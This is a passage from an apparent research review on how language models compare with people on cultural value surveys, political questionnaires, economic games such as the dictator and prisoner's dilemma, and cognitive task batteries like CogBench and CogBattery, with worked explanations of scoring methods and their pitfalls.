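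The language of the prompt changes models' answers, but not in a consistent cultural direction. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that switching from English to the local language made Claude's answers less individualist and Gemini's more individualist, when the user's country was stated in both languages. Both effects were statistically weak, and GPT-5.4 showed no significant effect. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgements varied between languages but did not preserve the differences between countries. The model's judgements best matched those of Western, rich and democratic countries.

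Naming a country can also produce a stereotype. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, their model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%. About 31% of Russians chose that answer, the same share as among Americans.

### Forced choices and free answers

All these comparisons require a model to choose from fixed options or estimate how people would choose, which users seldom ask it to do. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used the Political Compass Test to study how much this matters. The test has 62 statements, each with four levels of agreement and no neutral option, and places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Ten of the 12 earlier papers that used the test on language models had prompts that pushed the model to pick an option.

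When not forced to choose an answer, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never gave a valid one, and even the most compliant did so only about three-quarters of the time. In most of the invalid answers, the models stated that they had no personal opinions, and in many they argued both sides. Forcing an answer therefore replaces what may be a model's most typical behaviour, declining to take a side.

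The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write blog posts and similar texts that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in its own writing. Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement. A tendency to agree in questionnaires or a tendency to disagree in opinion pieces could explain this pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two.

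Small changes in wording also moved the models' multiple-choice scores by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, so their general region was more stable than their exact position, as it was on the map of cultures.

Later researchers have kept forced choices partly to save computing. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same test for millions of responses and argues that open-ended answers would take too much computing at that scale. Others have looked for a compromise. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) collects both ratings and open-ended answers on the same cultural dimensions and has a jury of models score the open-ended ones. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the WVS measures into concrete situations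 and converts the models' choices back into map positions. These situations are closer to ordinary use, but the human positions still come from people who answered the original questions, so a gap between a model and a country could partly reflect the difference between the tests.

Refusals are a further problem because they are most common on the questions that separate cultures best. Llama 3.1 8B refused the homosexuality and abortion questions under all 30 prompts that Nguyen and Ahmad tried. Rewording a question to get an answer is also risky. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, AceGPT's refusals became harder to detect and the question became the least reliable of the ten.

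## Economic games

People can claim to be generous without giving anything up, so economists often study generosity, trust and caution through games in which players divide or risk money. Researchers can give a language model the same instructions and record its move, which lets them compare people and models on one axis, usually measured in dollars, without relying on self-descriptions.

### The games and what they measure

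Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, used six well-known games in the versions that MobLab, an online teaching platform, runs in economics classes:

- **Dictator game.** One player divides $100 with another, who has to accept. Keeping everything pays best, so giving money away is taken as a sign of altruism.
- **Ultimatum game.** A proposer offers to split $100, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The offer is a measure of fairness, and turning down money to punish a low offer is a measure of spite.
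- **Trust game.** An investor sends any part of $100 to a banker. The amount triples, and the banker decides how much to return. The investment shows trust, and the return shows reciprocity, fairness and altruism.
- **Bomb risk game.** A player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a point for each, but gets nothing if one of them holds the bomb. Opening n boxes earns n × (100 − n) / 100 points on average, which is highest at n = 50. Opening fewer suggests an aversion to risk.
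- **Public goods game.** Four players have $20 each and contribute any part of it to a project that pays every player half of the total. A dollar contributed costs the giver 50 cents overall and earns the other three 50 cents each. The game measures cooperation against free-riding.
- **Repeated prisoner's dilemma.** In each of five rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn $400 each if both cooperate and $300 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $700 and the other gets nothing. Within a round, defecting always pays $300 more, but the other player can retaliate in the next one. The game measures cooperation, reciprocity and strategic thinking.

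One move can have several motives. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who offers half may care about fairness or may only want to avoid rejection. The dictator game removes the risk of rejection, and people then give much less. In the MobLab records used in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning et al., 2026), players on average offered $44.10 as proposers and gave $25.70 as dictators.

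### GPT-4 and the students

Mei and colleagues compared two OpenAI models from March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with 108,314 people from more than 50 countries. Of these, 88,595 had played the games, most of them college and high school students, and 19,719 had taken a Big Five test. Each model normally played each role in 30 separate sessions.

The researchers couldn't pay the models, so they asked each one what it would do with fictitious payoffs. This weakens the comparison, because the games are meant to make generosity expensive, and a model loses nothing by giving away $50. However, many of the students weren't paid either. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of MobLab data, which found patterns broadly like those in laboratory experiments regardless of the payment arrangements.

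The table compares GPT-4's moves with human averages. The human figures come from the records that Jackson and colleagues used, except the prisoner's dilemma figure, which comes from Mei and colleagues.

| Role | Average human choice | GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator, amount given | $25.70 | Always $50 |
| Ultimatum proposer, offer | $44.10 | Always $50 |
| Ultimatum responder, lowest acceptable offer | $34.90 | Most often $1, with a second peak at $50 |
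| Trust investor, amount sent | $42.00 | Most often $50 |
| Trust banker, amount returned out of $150 | $59.40 | Most often $100 |
| Public goods, contribution out of $20 | $8.90 | Most often $10 |
| Bomb risk, boxes opened | 45.4 | Most often 50 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation in round one | 45.1% | 91.7% |

GPT-4 was more generous than the median person and cooperated about twice as often as people did in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma. In calculated matchups with randomly chosen people, GPT-4's partners earned more than human players' partners in every game that had a partner. GPT-4 usually earned less than people did, but as an ultimatum proposer it averaged $45.98, compared with $33.51 for a human. Generosity is profitable in that role because people rarely reject an even split.

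When the other player defected in the first round, GPT-4 switched to defection in every session it had begun by cooperating. In most sessions it then went back to cooperating, even if the other player kept defecting.

Small changes to the prompt could also change the results. GPT-3.5 gave $35.20 on average as dictator but $46.20 when the researchers asked it to explain its choice. When told it was a mathematician, GPT-4 would usually accept $1 as responder.

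The models' personality scores would have been a poor guide to how they played these games. GPT-4 scored higher on agreeableness than only 32% of people, and GPT-3.5 higher than only 17%, yet both gave away more than people typically do. Two models are too few to test whether agreeableness and cooperation are related, and Mei and colleagues regard them as distinct.

To summarise play across the games, the researchers estimated how much weight a player seems to give its own earnings:

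value of a move = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

A completely selfish player has b = 1, and a player who cares only about the total has b = 0.5. The best fit was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people. These fits are weaker evidence of concern for the total than they appear, because with b = 0.5 every way of dividing $100 in the dictator game is worth $50, so any choice fits perfectly. The same is true of the banker in the trust game. Mei and colleagues recognise this and also fit a version with square roots, which favours even splits. In that version, people look somewhat more selfish and are easier to distinguish from the models.

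### What the behavioural Turing test rewards

Mei and colleagues then used the comparison to set a test with a pass mark. They drew one move at random from a model's sessions and one from the human data. The move that was more common among people counted as more typically human and won. If both were equally common, usually because they were the same move, the result was a tie.

Averaged over eight roles, GPT-4 won 45.2% of comparisons, tied 23.5% and lost 31.3%. When Mei and colleagues compared two random humans, each won 39.5% and they tied 21.1%. GPT-3.5 won only 30.0%. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 passes this test and GPT-3.5 fails it.

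It seems odd that a model could do better than people at being human. A made-up game with three possible moves shows how this happens. Suppose 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A player who always chooses A wins whenever the human chooses B or C, which is half the time, and ties the rest. For two random humans,

chance of a tie = 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.38

chance that a given one wins = (1 − 0.38) / 2 = 0.31

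The player with one fixed move wins 50% of draws and never loses, while a program that copied the human mixture of moves perfectly would win 31% and lose 31%. The test therefore favours making the most popular move over reproducing the variety in human play.

GPT-4's results as the proposer in the ultimatum game look like this example. It always offered $50, the most common human offer, and it won 66.1% of draws, tied 33.9% and lost none. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same rule worked against GPT-4. Most people defected in the first round, so GPT-4 could win only when it defected and the human cooperated, which happened in 3.8% of draws (0.083 × 0.451). A program that always defected would never have lost, even though 45% of people cooperated.

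Mei and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and describe an alternative. An interrogator who also knew how the model plays could use Bayes' rule to work out which move more probably came from a person. In the example, people choose A half the time and the machine chooses it every time, so, if a human and a machine are equally likely beforehand,

chance that A came from a human = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3

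If the interrogator knew that the fixed player always chooses A, B and C could only have come from a human, so the fixed player would lose every draw in which the two moves differ. It would still tie whenever the human also chose A, so the footnote is wrong that it would "always lose". Mei and colleagues prefer their own version because Turing's interrogator had no prior knowledge of the machine. That is a fair reading of Turing, but passing their version shows only that a model's moves are common among humans.

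GPT-4's lack of variety matters mainly when the model is used to represent a population, since one person might also repeat the same move. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), Mei warns that ChatGPT's preferences are "much narrower than the human distribution", which limits its use in areas such as product design and policymaking.

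The later study *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compares language models with what it calls decision models on seven of the positions from these games. Every language model had a higher win rate in the Turing test than the best decision models, but the best decision models matched the full range of human play more closely.

### Whether newer models play like people

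In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on tasks that include nine MobLab game roles. Six had extra training on data about human behaviour, and the other 14 were general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put all moves on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's moves and people's. The general-purpose models had average distances of 16.9 to 31.4, compared with about 2 for resampled human data.

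When a model always makes the same move, this distance is the average gap between that move and people's moves, which makes it possible to guess what some models did. All nine proprietary models had the same distance in the dictator game, 25.8, which is about what a model would get by giving $50 every time. Eight of the nine had a distance of 17.7 in the bomb risk game, which fits opening 50 boxes every time. These habits, which GPT-4 had in 2023, seem to have become standard among proprietary models.

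The models differed more in the prisoner's dilemma. All three Claude models had a distance of 57.0 from the mix of human choices, which is the distance a model would have if it always cooperated and 43% of people did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a distance of 15.0.

Huang and colleagues also compared the spread of human and model answers across their game and survey tasks. The leading general-purpose models reproduced 53 to 70% of the human standard deviation. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reproduced 93%.

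The models predicted the variety in human choices better than they reproduced it in their own moves. When the researchers asked for the whole distribution of human choices in a game instead of repeatedly asking for a single move, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average distance fell from 21.3 to 5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 24.9 to 6.5. Asking for a prediction had also helped most models with the value surveys. The instructions for single moves told the model only that it was a player in an economics game and did not mention imitating a population. A model that gives half every time may therefore simulate a population poorly even if it can predict how people play.

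Extra training can narrow the gap between models and people. Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B, on a mixture of games, surveys and research papers, then tested them on people who were not in the training data. The match to human distributions improved by 46 to 63%, while predictions about individuals improved by only 4 to 12%.

Some language models cooperate much more than people and others much less, so the earlier finding that chatbots cooperate more than people does not hold for all models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round experiments.

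The developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size or generation did. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated 69 to 72% of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the newer, larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

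These rates aren't strictly comparable with the human figure of 37%. The models played ten rounds against one another and against fixed strategies such as always defecting, and a model that retaliates will look less cooperative when more of its opponents defect.

The last round is a cleaner test because nobody can retaliate after it. People's cooperation typically falls to 10–20% by then. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, or may simply not reason backwards from the end of the game, but these explanations can't be separated from the moves alone.

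### Describing players with a few traits

Jackson and colleagues, a team that includes the four people who wrote *A Turing Test*, used a language model to describe people. They give the model a type vector, a short list of traits each set at a level from 1 to 5. For example, the vector (2, 4) might become a prompt that describes a player as "Altruism: 2 out of 5" and "Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". The model then chooses a move in each game, and the researchers look for the levels that bring its moves closest to a person's.

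The study used five traits (altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust), which give 5⁵ = 3,125 possible types. It ran the types on GPT-4.1 and compared the results with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles. The roles leave out the prisoner's dilemma and add three games, about guessing numbers, producing oil and sharing a fishing ground.

The researchers first tried to match the overall distribution of human moves in each role. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 mostly made one or two different moves. Mixing types that differed only in risk aversion brought it much closer to people in every role. Adding strategic sophistication and then trust gave a close match in most roles, and the remaining two traits helped little. However, this kind of match is fairly easy to achieve, because three traits give 125 types and the researchers chose the proportions of the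 types separately for each role, so the same mix didn't have to explain play in two games.

Matching individuals is harder, because one type has to fit a person's moves in several games. The researchers looked for the best-fitting type for each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. The typical person's moves differed from those of GPT-4.1 under its ordinary prompt by 28.8% of the available range. Choosing the best level of a single trait cut the difference to 13.2%, and most of the further improvement came from the next two traits. The best-fitting types formed fewer than a dozen clusters, including a cautious, fair one and a strategic, risk-seeking one. For 448 people, about a quarter, even the best-fitting type differed by more than 10% of the range on average.

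In the strictest test, the researchers left out one game, chose a person's type from their moves in the other games, and used that type to predict the missing move. They compared the errors with those of a machine-learning model trained on other people's moves in the missing game, which were not used in the type-based predictions. The average error of the type-based predictions was 1.11 times the model's. Guessing with a randomly chosen person's move gave 1.43 times the model's error.

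The figure of 1.11 somewhat understates the error, because the researchers picked the best number of traits for each game after seeing the results. With one set of traits for all games, the lowest ratio was 1.24, using strategic sophistication alone. The machine-learning model was wrong by 19% of the range on average, so a ratio of 1.24 means an error of about 24% of the range, or $24 when the choice runs from $0 to $100. The types therefore have some value for predicting individuals' choices, but are not very precise.

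### Why a good fit does not reveal people's traits

Jackson and colleagues caution against concluding that human players differ mainly in risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, because the method compares moves without measuring motives. If GPT-4.1 gives half of the money whether its prompt says "high altruism" or "high fairness", a person who gives half fits either description.

The words may also change the model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with their ordinary meaning. To check this, the researchers repeated the matching with traits that should be irrelevant, such as a preference for the colour orange or the amount of milk in coffee. Even a single irrelevant trait improved the fit substantially over the ordinary prompt. Changing the trait's level made GPT-4.1's moves vary, and the search could pick whichever version was closest to each person.

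The economic traits did better than the irrelevant ones, and adding more irrelevant traits soon stopped helping, so the wording isn't arbitrary. For example, altruism mainly affected giving and had little effect on the number of boxes opened. Four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, responded to the trait words much as GPT-4.1 did (correlations of 0.83 to 0.88), so the results are less likely to be a quirk of one model. But this is evidence about how models interpret the words, and people who play cautiously could still have reasons that none of the five words describes.

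The choice of traits also depends on the task. When the researchers used only one trait with three levels, agreeableness, one of the Big Five, matched individuals better than any other trait, including the economic ones. With two or more traits, the economic ones matched better.

Jackson and colleagues therefore treat the number of traits as more informative than their names. They describe three as an upper limit, since two better-chosen traits might be enough to approximate play in these ten roles.

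## Batteries of cognitive tasks

A wrong answer in a memory or attention task can have several causes, just as a move in an economic game can have several motives. Cognitive psychologists narrow down the possible causes by testing people under two conditions that differ in a single respect. In the Stroop task, for example, people see colour words in coloured ink and name the ink colour. When the word RED appears in red, reading the word also gives the right answer. When it appears in blue, people have to ignore the word and answer "blue", which takes longer and leads to more mistakes.

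The difference in accuracy between conditions can be more informative than overall accuracy. Suppose two systems each answer 80% of the items correctly, and word and colour match in half of the items. System A gets 80% right in both conditions, while system B gets 100% right when word and colour match and 60% when they conflict. The difference is zero for A and 40 percentage points for B, so the word seems to interfere only with B's answers.

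The effect direction is which condition produces more errors. A model can match the human direction by doing worse under conflict and still make far more errors than people do, or different ones. Researchers have combined many such tasks into batteries to see how often this happens.

### CogBench

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, gave 35 models seven experiments on learning and decision-making. They scored how well each model did and also took ten measures of how it made its choices:

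| Experiment | What the participant does | Behavioural measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Judges which of two urns a ball came from | Weight given to the initial odds; weight given to the ball's colour |
| Horizon task | Chooses between two slot machines, with one or six choices left | Directed exploration (trying the less familiar machine); random exploration |
| Restless bandit | Chooses between two machines that swap payoffs every few trials, and rates its confidence | Metacognition (whether confidence tracks being right) |
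| Instrumental learning | Learns which option in each of four pairs pays more | Learning rate; optimism bias (learning more from good surprises than bad ones) |
| Two-step task | Makes a choice that leads to one of two places, then looks for treasure there | Model-basedness (planning with knowledge of where choices lead) |
| Temporal discounting | Chooses between less money now and more money later | Preference for the earlier payment |
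| Balloon task | Inflates a balloon that earns more as it grows but may burst | Risk-taking |

Coda-Forno and colleagues put every measure on a scale where 0 is an agent that chooses at random and 1 is the average person:

scaled score = (model − random agent) / (average person − random agent)

If people average 70 points, a random agent gets 50 and a model gets 80, the model's scaled score is (80 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 1.5. Scaling makes scores comparable across tasks, but it ignores how much people differ, so a score of 1.5 could be common among people or extremely rare.

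GPT-4 and Claude 1 reached human level on five of the six performance scores. Temporal discounting has no performance score because it has no right answer. But none of the seven best-known models behaved like people on most of the ten measures of behaviour. In the horizon task, nearly all of them beat the average person while exploring less. In the balloon task, models tended either to take no risks or to risk everything. Both strategies earn little, and Llama 2 70B and its chat version got the same score even though they used opposite ones.

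To plot all the models together, the researchers used UMAP, an algorithm that reduces many measures to a two-dimensional map and is designed to keep similar models close together. Models post-trained on human ratings of their answers were about twice as close to people on this map as the others, but only 11.7% closer in the original ten measures. The 11.7% figure is more reliable because UMAP distorts distances to make clusters visible.

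Larger models performed better and planned more in the two-step task, while the amount of training data made no clear difference. Of the 35 models, 24 were versions of Llama 2, so these comparisons rest on fewer than 35 independent cases. The statistical analysis grouped related models to account for this, but grouping doesn't make the sample more varied.

*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) found a similar mismatch in newer models that return a quick choice instead of text. One model, Nox, got 86% of answers right in a learning task where guessing would get 33%. People do worse in this task when they have more items to keep track of, but the number of items affected Nox much less. In the horizon task, having more choices left affected all eight models less than it affects people.

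### CogBattery

CogBench used human data mainly to set its scale, whereas *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared each kind of error with people's. The researchers tested 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from 23 families and with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. The battery has 13 established tasks in five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. No group of people has taken all 13 tasks, so the researchers compared the models' results on each task with data from an earlier human study of that task. Most of these datasets include records for individual participants.

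Each model answered every step once, at temperature 0. Three small models reasoned before answering, and the other 51 answered directly.

One of the working-memory tasks is the n-back. In its 2-back version, the participant sees letters one at a time and decides whether each is the same as the letter two places earlier. In the sequence

1: G  2: V  3: g

the right answer for the third letter is MATCH, because capitals don't matter. Some of the letters that don't match are lures, which repeat a letter from a nearby but wrong position, such as the one just before.

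Both people and models answered MATCH more often to lures than to ordinary non-matching letters. But the models also answered MATCH to 32.8% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7.1% for people. This excess appeared in 39 of the 54 models, and it was nearly as large after the researchers removed 16 models that gave almost the same answer every time. The models answered MATCH only 4.8 percentage points more often to real matches than to lures, while the difference in people was 36.7 points. Testing only for the lure effect would have made the models look human-like, even though they mostly couldn't do the task.

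For the Stroop task, Hou and colleagues replaced the ink with a written label. The model might see the word RED with the colour label BLUE, and the right answer is BLUE. The errors that conflict adds are

models: 0.926 − 0.555 = 0.371

people: 0.976 − 0.925 = 0.051

where the first number is accuracy when word and colour match and the second is accuracy when they conflict. On conflicting items, the models gave the word itself 37.6% of the time, which accounts for about 84% of their errors. People did so 4.2% of the time. Every model family showed more interference than people.

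### Stated confidence and wagers

In the calibration task, models answered two-choice questions in French and rated their confidence. They were right 65.9% of the time with an average confidence of 85.9%, while people were right 72.2% of the time with an average confidence of 79.3%.

Overconfident ratings can still be useful if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the type-2 AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model rates its two right answers 90 and 80, and its two wrong answers 80 and 60. The right answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs and ties in the fourth, so the AUROC is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. Ratings that carry no information give 0.5. People averaged 0.714 and models 0.573.

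The probabilities that the models assigned to the two answers predicted correctness better than their stated confidence did. For the 41 models where Hou and colleagues could read both probabilities on at least half the questions, the probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.763, slightly above the human figure, while stated confidence gave 0.569. The researchers set that threshold after seeing the data, but the AUROC for the probabilities was still 0.705 with 48 models. The models therefore seem to contain information about which answers are likely to be right, but their confidence ratings don't reflect most of it.

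In the wagering task, models judged whether strings of letters followed a grammar, then bet one or two imaginary sweets on each judgement instead of giving a rating. Thirty-seven of the 54 models never changed their bet (29 always bet low and eight always bet high). Gemma 3 27B judged 86.7% of the strings correctly but bet low every time.

A rerun suggested that this apparent excess of caution reflects a preference for one label. The researchers labelled the two bets A and B, then swapped the labels. Of 51 models, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for, and only seven mostly followed the amount. A similar preference for certain positions and numbers distorts models' questionnaire answers. The published human data don't show how many people always make the same bet, so there is no human figure to compare with the 37 models.

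### Which gaps shrink in larger models

The table gives averages for people, for all 54 models, and for the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues picked these measures after seeing some results, so the measures are better suited to describing the models than to testing a prediction.

| Measure | People | All models | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-back, false alarms to ordinary letters | 0.071 | 0.328 | 0.422 |
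| Stroop, errors added by conflict | 0.051 | 0.371 | 0.094 |
| Stated confidence, AUROC | 0.714 | 0.573 | 0.688 |
| Digit span, accuracy forward minus backward | 0.047 | 0.419 | 0.198 |
| False-belief stories, accuracy | 0.983 | 0.772 | 0.905 |
| Operation span, letters recalled between sums | 0.763 | 0.582 | 0.906 |
| Go/no-go, responses when none was due | 0.214 | 0.254 | 0.000 |

Larger models close most of the gap with people on the Stroop task and on confidence, and part of it on backward digits and false beliefs. On the 2-back, they made more false alarms than the average model. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for their excess over people is wide, from 0.095 to 0.644, and the trend with size across the panel was not statistically reliable. Greater size evidently doesn't remove this error, but the data are not enough to conclude that it makes the error worse.

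On the last two measures, larger models surpassed people. In the go/no-go task, the participant responds to one colour and holds back for any other. People respond by mistake on about a fifth of the hold-back trials, and none of the nine larger models did. As a model improves, it can therefore become more like people and then, once it surpasses them, less like them. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one human standard deviation from the human average, and this distance didn't shrink consistently as models got larger.

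Some of the gaps could come from models that couldn't do the tasks at all, so Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the models that passed a minimal check on each task. The 2-back excess was 0.266 among the 32 that passed, about the same as before. However, the check was easy, and 19 of the 32 had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on matches and on non-matches) below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Only the three small models that reason before answering reached 80%. None of the nine larger models reasons first, so the comparison doesn't show how a large reasoning model would do.

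### Whether the human groupings fit models

The five groups of tasks come from human psychology. If this grouping also described models, a model's score on one working-memory task should help predict its score on another, beyond what its general performance predicts.

Hou and colleagues tested whether psychologists' groupings of 13 tasks help predict models' scores. They left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task from a single summary of its scores on the other 12. Adding the average of the other tasks in the same group reduced the error by 3.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. The researchers also tried all 600,600 ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes. About 15% did at least as well as the psychologists' groups, so the psychologists' groups had no reliable advantage over random ones.

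To check whether the test found nothing because it was too weak, the researchers simulated scores in which tasks from the same group correlated about as strongly as they do in one human sample. In 97 of 100 simulations, at most 5% of random groupings matched the real one, so the test would probably have detected groups of human strength. The evidence that people and models differ in this respect is weaker. Among 345 people who had done five of the tasks, the average correlation was 0.16 higher within groups than between them. The corresponding difference in models was −0.02, but the uncertainty interval for the gap between these two figures includes zero.

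One broad dimension accounts for most of what the models' scores have in common. It rises with model size (r = 0.80) and resembles the general ability factors that other researchers have found in benchmark scores. Digit span and n-back scores correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models. Because a model's high score on one of these tasks does little to predict its score on the other, it is risky to call either score a measure of the model's "working memory".

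### Misunderstood instructions

GPT-3.5 did badly on the 2-back and 3-back, and an earlier study by Dongyu Gong and colleagues concluded from this that it had a working-memory limit of about three items, similar to people's. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), Hu and Lewis tested another possibility, that some models were doing the wrong task.

Hu and Lewis had models write out each comparison, as in "a and k are different", which showed which earlier letter a model had looked up. Under 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B looked up the right letter 9% of the time. It nearly always compared each letter with the one just before, so it was doing the 1-back task almost perfectly. Hu and Lewis explained the task again, as an experimenter would to a person who did this. They gave the model ten short practice sequences and corrected each mistake, but it never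 got two sequences in a row right.

Gemma 2 27B started with the correct task but drifted to the 1-back about halfway through the 24 letters. When the researchers planted 1-back answers in its earlier replies, it gave more of them afterwards, so it seems to have been copying its own mistakes. GPT-3.5 was in the same middle-performing group. It found the right letter 51% of the time on the 2-back, compared with 99% for Llama 3.1 70B. Even on the 10-back, Llama found the right letter 57% of the time, or 72% after worked examples of every easier version, which is hard to reconcile with a general limit of three items.

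Slipping into the 1-back task explains some n-back failures, but probably not the main one in CogBattery, which is false alarms to ordinary letters. A model doing the 1-back task would accept lures that repeat the previous letter but correctly reject ordinary letters. The false alarms to ordinary letters need another cause, such as a preference for answering MATCH or a failure to compare the letters at all. CogBattery asks only for MATCH or NO MATCH, so its data can't distinguish between these causes.

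### Turning laboratory tasks into text

In CogBattery's n-back task, the earlier letters stay in the model's context, whereas people have to remember them. The task therefore measures whether a model can find the right letter, and the model's errors are not evidence of limited memory. The effect of keeping earlier material in context is clearest in a word-learning task. People recalled 7.2 of 16 words after the first round and gained about 1.5 words with each further round. The models still had the list in their context, so they did not need to learn it. They recalled 13.5 words after the first round and slightly fewer after that.

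The models were under no time pressure either. Much of the human Stroop effect is a delay, because people slow down to avoid mistakes, but the text version records only mistakes. The conflict is also different in the text version. People have to suppress the highly practised habit of reading to name a colour, while the model reads two words and has to report the one the instructions specify. As Hou and colleagues acknowledge, nobody gave the text versions to people, so part of every gap may come from rewriting the task.

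Suketu Patel and colleagues showed closed models images of coloured words, as described in PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* (2026). Their findings suggest that the Stroop result isn't only a product of the text version or of small open models. People stay accurate on long lists, but when the words and colours conflicted, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in a list of five words, 57% in a list of ten and 15% in a list of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held for lists of up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025.

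Small changes to a task can matter as much as the choice of model. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six open models a flanker task, in which the participant responds to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB and ignores the rest. The models were nearly perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response as the middle one. When they called for the other response, accuracy fell to about 40 to 60%, roughly chance level, against 93 to 96% in people. In CogBattery's flanker task, which uses arrows, conflict raised the error rate by only 12.5 percentage points. De Langis and colleagues suggest that their models may have had trouble ignoring the other letters or may have failed to identify the middle one.

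The study, published in its final form as *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), averaged results over 30 versions of each prompt to guard against odd wording. It deliberately left out reasoning models because the human experiments demand fast responses that leave no time for deliberation. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes the models most likely to succeed. The title also fits the earlier results, in which the models repeated lists of 50 digits almost without error, while people typically manage seven.

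*CogGym*, a newer collection, avoids several of these problems. Ying and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments into a format that generates both a web page for people and a matching prompt for models, and ran them on 50 open and closed models. They also recruited 521 people to repeat 15 of the experiments. The new human averages agreed with the original ones better (an average R² of 0.84) than Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers did (0.62), so the conversion and noisy data can't explain the whole gap between the model and people. Across all the text experiments, the best model reached 0.59, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants.

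CogGym covers everyday judgements about causes, blame and other people's minds, and has no interactive tasks such as card sorting with feedback. Its R² is also a different sort of measure. It is the squared correlation between average human and average model answers, so a model whose effects were all seven times as large as people's could still score a perfect 1. (Predicting what each person will do requires trial-by-trial records, such as those in the Psych-201 collection.)

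Contamination is another concern, since the Stroop and n-back tasks are famous and models have probably been trained on descriptions of them. Hou and colleagues didn't test for this. Ying and colleagues asked models to name the paper behind each experiment from its materials alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175, and better title recall was not significantly associated with a closer match to people. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can learn a finding without learning the paper's title. But recognising a test doesn't guarantee passing it. In Patel's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified a Stroop image without any instructions and then got three of its ten colours wrong.

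### Biases that vanish, grow or reverse

Dividing a model's effect by the human effect shows how the two compare:

relative effect = model's difference between conditions / people's difference between conditions

A relative effect of 1 means the model's effect is the same size as the human one. Values between 0 and 1 mean the model shows a weaker effect, values above 1 mean a stronger one, and negative values mean an effect in the opposite direction. In CogBattery, the average model's relative effect was 0.371 / 0.051 = 7.3 on the Stroop task. It was 0.36 on a false-memory task, in which people who have studied a list of related words wrongly recognise a related word that was not on it.

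*How human is the machine?* (Stamatogiannakis, Ghodsinia and colleagues, 2025) found the same variety in well-known judgement biases. In ten experiments with 66,000 conversations, models reduced or corrected some human biases, exaggerated others and sometimes showed the opposite bias. Their answers to the same or similar prompts also changed after a delay, and differed between models and between independent studies. A company that uses models in place of consumers therefore couldn't correct the results by scaling every effect by the same factor.

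Replications of published psychology experiments have been more encouraging about effect direction. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a study led by Ziyan Cui in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81% of main effects and 46 to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one condition depends on another. GPT-4's effects were often larger than the human ones, and some were significant where the original study had found no significant effect. A researcher who used the model to decide which experiments to run on people would predict the direction of a fair number of effects correctly but would tend to overestimate their size.

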